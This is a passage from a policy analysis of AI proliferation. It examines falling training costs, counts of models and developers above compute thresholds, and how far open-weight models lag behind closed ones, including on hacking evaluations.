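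Faster investment has the opposite effect. The simple model holds everyone's budget fixed, but the leaders' budgets have grown rapidly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The two rates are consistent because chips now deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that compute grows between four- and sixfold a year. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the European Union's threshold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extrapolates the trend in costs to training runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. Total spending on compute, which includes more than training runs, has grown even faster at some companies. According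 to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Leaders may also keep their best methods to themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested how much such secrets matter. They used a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. Some developers turned compute into scores far more efficiently than others, by a factor of up to 61 among smaller models. But for the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

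This suggests that the leaders are ahead mostly because of money and chips, and that private methods matter more for making good small models. I would not rely on the figure for how fast the frontier grew, though.

The compute behind the top models reportedly rose nearly 5,000-fold, whereas growth of fivefold a year for two years would be only 25-fold. The gap is partly because the best early model in the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4.

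### How fast the cost of a fixed level has fallen

Better methods can reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, DeepSeek's V3 was the best open model of its kind when it was released in December 2024, and DeepSeek trained it with a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3, the next best. Researchers have two main ways of estimating a yearly rate of improvement from such cases.

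Some studies fit a statistical model to many releases at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into a single scale of capability. With training compute held fixed, capability rose by 0.297 units a year. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. A year of progress therefore raised capability as much as 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77 such multiplications, or about a sixfold increase in compute (e^1.77 ≈ 6). This means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though the plausible range runs from no fall to 50-fold.

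The other way is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a trend line to those models. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the typical score level, and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average over all levels. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold. Scher prefers this method partly because the *Rosetta Stone* estimate uses only 12 Llama models to work out the effect of compute.

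Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho (February 2026), reviews these and other estimates, whose error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, including progress in the later stages of training. The last column of the table combines each rate with the 1.4-fold yearly gain from chips in the example.

| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed level | Time for $100 million to become $1 million |
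|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 3.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model of many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI | Judgement after reviewing the estimates | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.7 years |
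| Scher | Judgement after fitting lines to releases of 2023–2025 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.4 years |

Official documents tend to use the older, lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, gives a rate of two- to sixfold a year, citing research from 2024.

Scher's data also allow a fairly direct test of Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast, because GPT-4 is the first model in the data to score above 20 on the index Scher used. Between March 2023 and July 2025, the compute needed to reach 20 fell 8.6-fold a year, or about 150-fold in total. Chips also got cheaper, so a model that cost $100 million at the start of that period would have cost about $300,000 by the end. Even if that estimate exaggerates the fall tenfold, the cost dropped to a few million dollars in under two and a half years. Kapoor and Narayanan were right about costs, and their forecast may have been too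 cautious.

The method probably does exaggerate. One of the models that beat GPT-4's score, EXAONE 4.0, has only 1.2 billion weights, and a model that small is unlikely to match GPT-4 at everything. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones often do worse at recalling facts. The index also includes tasks that hardly anyone was training models for in 2023, which makes older models look worse than they seemed at the time. A critic who replied to Scher said that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold a year was too low.

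These costs cover only computing. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and their salaries don't fall every year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimate of 2.7-fold a year implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible. They trained small Transformers, the design behind today's leading language models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer itself, reduced it about eightfold in total.

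They found much of the missing gain by comparing designs at different scales. The LSTM, an older design, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend is extended to about 10^22 operations, a typical large training budget in 2023, the Transformer is 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold over eleven years, which is slower than the improvement in chips.

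A developer with a small budget has therefore gained much less from the same published inventions than a large company has. The performance effect applies to both, but it is largest at the highest levels of spending.

Followers can still reach old capabilities with much less compute. If a model originally took an enormous amount of compute, the efficiency gain that matters for copying it is the large one found at that scale. But most of that gain came from a single design change, the switch to Transformers. This is a problem for the objection because GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so the same switch can't reduce the compute needed to match it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one sequence of recent models improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent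 Algorithms* explains that one old invention produces larger gains as compute grows, which looks like a stream of new inventions.

These results call for caution because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, and Epoch AI describes the extrapolation, across about five orders of magnitude, as heroic. A design change made before GPT-4 also can't explain why matching GPT-4 became so much cheaper afterwards. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress from algorithms at only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size are held fixed. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the rest. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and train small models on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3%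 of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original, so some of the measured fall in cost is a saving that followers can make only after somebody else has trained a larger model.

### Reasoning models and the cost of running a model

Since September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. These reasoning models get part of their ability from further training after the text-prediction stage and part from the compute they use on each answer. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute. Its index of the best models' capabilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

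This makes training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training and used a smaller model. A regulator ranking the two by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Developers also publish little about how much compute the later stages use, so outsiders often can't tell how large a training run was.

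Some of the apparent fall in training costs comes from shifting costs from training to use. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run on the tests because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per word.

Running costs are also falling, but more slowly than advertised prices suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites figures showing that the price of a fixed capability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) counts the full cost of running each benchmark and finds that it falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms account for about 3-fold of that.

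How much running costs matter depends on the task. Scher argues that they rarely stop a criminal, and cites an experiment in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. A cheap model given a long time to reason may be good enough for someone who needs only one success. But a company or government that wants millions of long tasks done faces a large inference bill, so whoever owns the most chips keeps an advantage even when everyone has equally good models.

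### Fixed dangers and moving ones

Premise 1 holds for any fixed level of capability. Even if algorithms improve only 1.6-fold a year, the cost of matching a given model falls a hundredfold in under six years, so no government can rely on the price of training to keep a particular capability scarce for decades. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve works only for a while, because dangerous training runs eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Some capabilities take little compute from the start. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so a threshold designed for large language models would not have caught it.

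The objection is strong where a fixed capability is enough to do harm and better models don't help the defence much. Biology may be like this. A very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly weaker one. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model. If that model can help to make such an agent, the leaders' progress since then does little to reduce the danger.

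The objection is much weaker against rules for the newest models. Even as costs fall, the few developers who spend the most will usually be the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the time before others catch up to make those developers test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and to use the leading models to repair weaknesses before people can exploit them with less capable models. Even a short lead could help in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it.

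## How many near-frontier models and developers there are

Training a model as good as GPT-4 has become far cheaper since 2023, and premise 2 of the objection is that more developers can therefore do it. Lower cost alone doesn't establish this, because a developer also needs chips, engineers and a reason to spend the money. Testing the premise requires a count, and the best available is Epoch AI's list of publicly announced models that took at least 10^25 operations to train. That is the European Union's threshold, and about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

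### How Epoch AI finds the models

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch AI therefore starts with the companies that have enough hardware to train one above the compute threshold (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance) and reviews all their recent releases. To find lesser-known developers, it searches benchmarks and leaderboards, including two that focus on China, for any model that scores at least as well as the weakest models already known to be above the threshold. It also checks the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

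Epoch AI then estimates the compute used to train each candidate. Some developers publish the number of weights and the amount of training data, which is enough for the rule of thumb in section 1. For others, Epoch AI knows roughly which chips ran and for how long. When neither is available, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. Its estimate is the median over the benchmarks.

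Epoch AI tested this method on models whose true compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The worst error was for DeepSeek-V2, whose compute the method overestimated by a factor of 4.6. An outsider can't tell from high scores alone whether a developer used a lot of compute or unusually efficient methods, so the list may include a few efficient developers that never crossed the threshold.

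The method doesn't work for reasoning models, because part of their score comes from the compute they use while answering. Epoch AI included OpenAI's o1 and o3 anyway, because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output quality with that of a Meta model slightly below 10^25.

### Twelve developers

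By June 2025 the list had 33 models. Sorted by developer, it looks like this:

| Country | Developer | Models | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| | Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| | Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| | xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| | Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
| | Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) |
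| | Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| China | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| | ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| | Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |
| France | Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

GPT-4 was the only such model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By the end of that year there were four, from three developers. The number of developers grew from one to twelve in a little over two years, so premise 2 is right that it is rising. But twelve is still few enough for a regulator to keep track of each one, and seven American companies made 26 of the 33 models.

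The total is approximate. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, and Inflection, Huawei and Aramco have no larger models. Inflection reported that its second entry, Inflection-2.5, took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it just below the threshold. Epoch AI kept it on the list because it assumed that the model took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI also couldn't rule out another 22 models, though it thought they were probably too small.

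The largest training run in June 2025 was Grok-3's, and a tenth of its compute, the threshold for near-frontier models, was 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models on the list have estimates above that threshold, and they come from five developers, all American: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Another eight models have no numerical estimate, but they all belong to OpenAI or Google, so they don't change the number of developers. This count also depends on narrow margins. Meta's model, which was still in training, exceeds the threshold by only 13%, and Z.ai's would exceed it if its estimate were 30% too low.

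### Who joined and who dropped out

The twelve include every developer that ever crossed the threshold, even if it has since stopped trying to keep up. Inflection was one of the first three, with a model in November 2023. Four months later Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Yet in April 2025 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, still cited the arrival of Inflection, xAI and Mistral as evidence that more developers were reaching the frontier.

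Mistral stayed in the field but fell behind. Its largest model on the list was trained with less than a twentieth of the compute used for Grok-3, which came out seven months later. Nvidia is in much the same position.

xAI went the other way. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26. Getting there required a computing cluster that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) valued at about $4 billion. So a new company can reach the top within two years if someone will pay for it on that scale, which is some way from Koonin's credit card and cloud account.

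There has been more change among developers of smaller models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses Epoch AI's data to count "notable" models, meaning those that set a record, attract many users or citations, cost over $1 million to train or are historically important. The United States released 50 in 2025 and China 30. The report names twenty organisations behind them, including Alibaba with 11 models, DeepSeek with four and Moonshot with three. None of these three companies was on the June list. Inflection, Mistral, Huawei and Aramco are not among the twenty. This suggests that most of the recent entrants are Chinese, but it doesn't show who can afford a 10^25 FLOP training run, because a model can be notable without being large.

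The developers at the very top have hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the compute used by five of the leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. These are the same five as in the near-frontier count of June 2025. Epoch AI does not say that no other developer belongs on the list, but it evidently thought these five were the most important to track.

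### Two forecasts

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They fitted their method to data from 2017 to 2023, and it works down from the total amount of compute:

1. Compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers use 40% of it to train models that they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes on experiments and on running models.
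3. Most of the training share goes to the biggest models. In past years, each tenfold step up in model size received about ten times as much compute in total, so models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take about 90%.
4. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
5. A program draws models at random within each size band until it has used up that band's compute. It repeats the whole exercise 1,000 times to get a range.

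The results are below, as medians with 90% ranges. The first three rows are running totals, and the last counts only the models released that year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

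Kumar and Manning found that the true counts for 2020 to 2023 fall inside their method's ranges, but this is a weak test because the method was fitted to data from those years. The estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had given the program the size of that year's largest model.

The later figures depend a lot on step 3. If smaller models get a larger share of the compute than they did in the past, the median for 2028 can rise from 165 to 359. That version gives 19 for the end of 2024, which is also close to the actual count, so the data are little help in choosing between the two versions.

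Epoch AI published its own projection a month later, starting with the size of the largest training run. It estimated this from hardware spending, the performance that money buys and the length of the run, then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one as in the past. Its median projection was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure falls to about 10 if investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up, and rises to about 80 if investment booms and spreads out. When Epoch AI tested the method on data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by five models on average.

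The two forecasts for the end of 2026 are 24 and 30 models above 10^26. Both teams used the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data.

Any forecast of the number of models above a threshold can also change considerably depending on what counts as one model. Epoch AI's projection counts only new training runs. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the two count as one model. The June list follows a similar rule but still has separate entries for o1 and o3. Epoch AI cites guidelines for the EU AI Act under which a modified model counts as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

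### Why fixed and moving thresholds disagree

In the forecast, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP more than triples in three years, while the number near the largest run stays at about 15 a year. The two counts diverge because a fixed threshold gets easier to cross every year, whereas a developer has to increase its compute as fast as the leader does to stay above a threshold that moves with the largest run. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, so one company could put many models above the EU's fixed threshold with a single data center.

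The steady 14 to 16 is also partly built into the method, as a simplified version of Kumar and Manning's calculation shows. Let T be all the compute that goes into training in a year and s the share that the largest run takes, so the largest run uses sT. Models within a factor of ten of it use 0.9T between them. A typical one is about 0.32 times the size of the largest, halfway between a tenth and one on a logarithmic scale. The number of these models is therefore

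0.9T / (0.32 × sT) ≈ 2.8 / s

However fast total training compute grows, the number of near-frontier models stays the same unless the largest run's share of that compute changes. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, there is room for five or six near-frontier models. If it takes 5%, there is room for 56. Kumar and Manning get a steady count because they assume that this share stays in the same range until 2028.

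It is unclear whether s will stay there. GPT-3 used 46% of the recorded training compute in 2020, the largest model of 2022 used 15%, and the largest of 2024 used about 10%. These three points are weak evidence that compute was spreading out among developers. The actual number of models near the largest run was 7 in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11, with no clear trend.

The number of large models depends heavily on the definition. Epoch AI's *AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. The top ten has ten places however many developers there are, so this label can't measure proliferation. "Large-scale" models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI knew of at least 324 likely ones by May 2025. In mid-2025, an accurate count of large models could therefore be in the hundreds, 33, or about half a dozen.

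A fixed threshold is the fairer test of premise 2, because the premise is about reaching a given level of capability. The number of models above a fixed threshold is clearly rising. The moving threshold is more relevant to someone who mainly worries about what the newest models can do, and there is little sign that many models exceed it.

Neither forecast covers the number of developers, which is the subject of premise 2. In mid-2025 there were 2.75 models above 10^25 for every developer. At that ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers. But the ratio was only 1.3 at the end of 2023, and it rose because companies already on the list kept releasing models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. If the ratio keeps rising, 60 is too high, perhaps by a lot. A regulator that licenses companies could manage even 60, but if it had to examine every new model before release,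 its workload would grow with the number of models.

### How the forecasts look at the end of 2026

The date for both teams' 2026 figures is near, but outsiders can't check the figures properly. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, amount of data or training time for several of their largest models. The most recent full count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP appears to be from June 2025.

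Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the pace in 2024 at roughly two new models above 10^25 a month. At that pace, the 33 models of June 2025 would have become 45 by the end of the year, which matches Kumar and Manning's median forecast, and about 69 by now, a little below their median of 77. Reaching 77 would have required a faster pace, and the best evidence on whether the pace increased is the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both are slower than the 4.1-fold growth in the forecast, although that figure also includes growth in the share of computing used for AI. The number of models above 10^25 is probably in the lower half of the forecast range.

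There is even less evidence about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The June 2025 list had two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called the compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Epoch AI's median projection was 10 such models by the start of 2026.

The largest training runs have grown more slowly than people expected. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, and it used barely more compute than Grok-3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written a few months after GPT-5's release, explains why. A run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 chips for three months, around half of OpenAI's supply, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason gave similar gains with much less compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he didn't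 expect a text-prediction run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

That may have been too cautious. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one recent training run used 1.3 × 10^27 operations and guesses that the model was Anthropic's Mythos 5. One model above 10^27 operations would be within Kumar and Manning's range of zero to five.

Which models count as near-frontier depends on the size of the largest training run, because the threshold is a tenth of it. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the longer it stays there, the more developers can afford to cross it, just as with a fixed threshold. If somebody has done a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 1.3 × 10^26, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 from the June 2025 list are above it. A regulator using a moving threshold would need to know the size of the largest run,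 which at present only its developer knows.

### Capable models that a compute count misses

DeepSeek isn't on the June list, though few people would leave it out of a list of important developers. Its V3 model has a mixture-of-experts design, which means that only part of the network works on each token. About 37 billion of V3's weights are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

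6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts it closer to a tenth of GPT-4's. On either estimate, V3 is well below the threshold, although it was the best open model of its time.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but the numbers are at least consistent with one another. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for export to China. Dividing the total training operations by that time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is between a sixth and a third of the chip's rated speed, depending on the number format, which is believable for a large training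 run. This check doesn't cover DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

A developer can get further below the threshold by starting from somebody else's model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a "sovereign" model, one meant to be under national control, that its makers produced by further training an existing model. They put their own training at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold. That figure excludes the original developer's training.

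Counting by company size instead would not help much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that DeepSeek is small relative to its influence, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also small by headcount. It recommends against using training compute alone, but accepts that compute may still be the most attractive cost-based measure.

More than twelve developers can therefore train a model as good as GPT-4. Nobody has published a full count, but it would surely include DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others among Stanford HAI's twenty organisations. A few dozen seems a reasonable guess. Kapoor and Narayanan expected more developers than a regulator could police, but an ordinary inspectorate could still handle the number that have publicly trained such a model. However, lists of announced models can't include anyone who trains in secret, and hiding is easier for a developer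 who needs only a third of 10^25 operations.

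## How far behind the followers are

A few dozen developers can probably now train a model as good as GPT-4, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Premise 3 of the objection is that followers arrive soon after the leaders. Testing it requires measuring the capability lag, the time followers take to match the leaders. Most researchers who measure the lag count open-weight models as the followers and closed models as the leaders, because nobody can withdraw a capability once anyone can download a model that has it.

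### From a score to a lag

To find the lag, take the follower's score, s, and look back to T(s), the first date on which a leading model scored at least as much. On any date t,

lag = t − T(s)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score that high.

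| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five lags average about three and a half months and show no clear trend. Ergo, which scores 323, is the best American open model but not the best open model overall, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out and scores higher. Without Ergo, the average lag is three months.

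The table gives each model's lag at release, which is the smallest lag that model will ever have. Because T(s) is fixed, the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models, and it was 93 days behind. If Moonshot published the weights of its predecessor, K3, on 27 July, as it had planned, K3 was about 195 days behind by the time K3.1 Pro came out. Lags at release therefore understate how far behind open models are between releases. The current lag is a better figure for judging what a criminal could download today.

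Measuring the lag retrospectively also leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December with a score of 368. No open model had reached that score, so the full length of its lead can't be measured yet.

### Four months or six

Epoch AI has estimated the average lag between open-weight and closed models using its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available with the earlier closed models that it had plausibly caught up with. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

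The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch AI defines "plausibly". Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI draws random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates the index for each sample, and counts how often the open model scores higher. It treats the open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of samples, which is generous to the followers. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

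Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates how the two-month figure arises. Its score of 151.6 falls between those of GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), both from November 2025, which suggests a lag of five months. But the uncertainty range for K2.6's score, 148 to 159, also includes the 156.1 of GPT-5.4, which was released only six weeks before K2.6.

The lag looks closer to six months. The open models trailed by an average of 8 points on the index (90% interval 7 to 11), and the leaders have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI itself compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

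Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of task that models can complete. The research organisation METR times how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 gets to about 12 hours. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, fitted trends to METR's data and found that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months, equivalent to closed models managing tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do at the same date. The doubling time links the two figures:

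lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 5.5 × 0.80 ≈ 4.4 months

So when a closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open model should manage about 7 hours.

Mozilla's fit also has the open models doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would take the lead in

log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

Epoch AI's average estimates of the gap rose from three months to four, so they don't show it narrowing. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the 4.4-month figure is probably more reliable than the two growth rates.

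A rich competitor with a closed model can catch up faster still. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, and it scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That equalled the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released six weeks earlier.

All these lags are far shorter than the two or three years that Bremmer and Suleyman forecast in 2023. Open models overtook even GPT-4 sooner than that. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, and another open model may have done so earlier.

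### Hacking skills

The lag in the skills that regulators worry about can be longer or shorter than the lag in general scores. Computer security is the only dangerous field in which several organisations have measured the lag, and most of their estimates are between four and seven months.

Epoch AI has a version of its index for security benchmarks. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart give the scores:

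| Model | Released | Security score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October 2026 | 171 |

In October, GLM-5.3 was therefore at the level the leading closed models had reached between March and April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

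Most of the difference between the security lag of six to seven months and the general lag of four comes from the method. The security figure compares best estimates, and Epoch AI's general lag is also six months when calculated that way. The security figure also gives the lag as of October, whereas Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, less than four months after GPT-5.5. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners had access at that point.

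The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published them in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI used two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** Each of 70 tasks needs a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, and each model had five attempts. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model of June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
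- **Simulated attacks.** In the main one, a model has to break through a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track during a long task. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the shorter lag doesn't show how quickly open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

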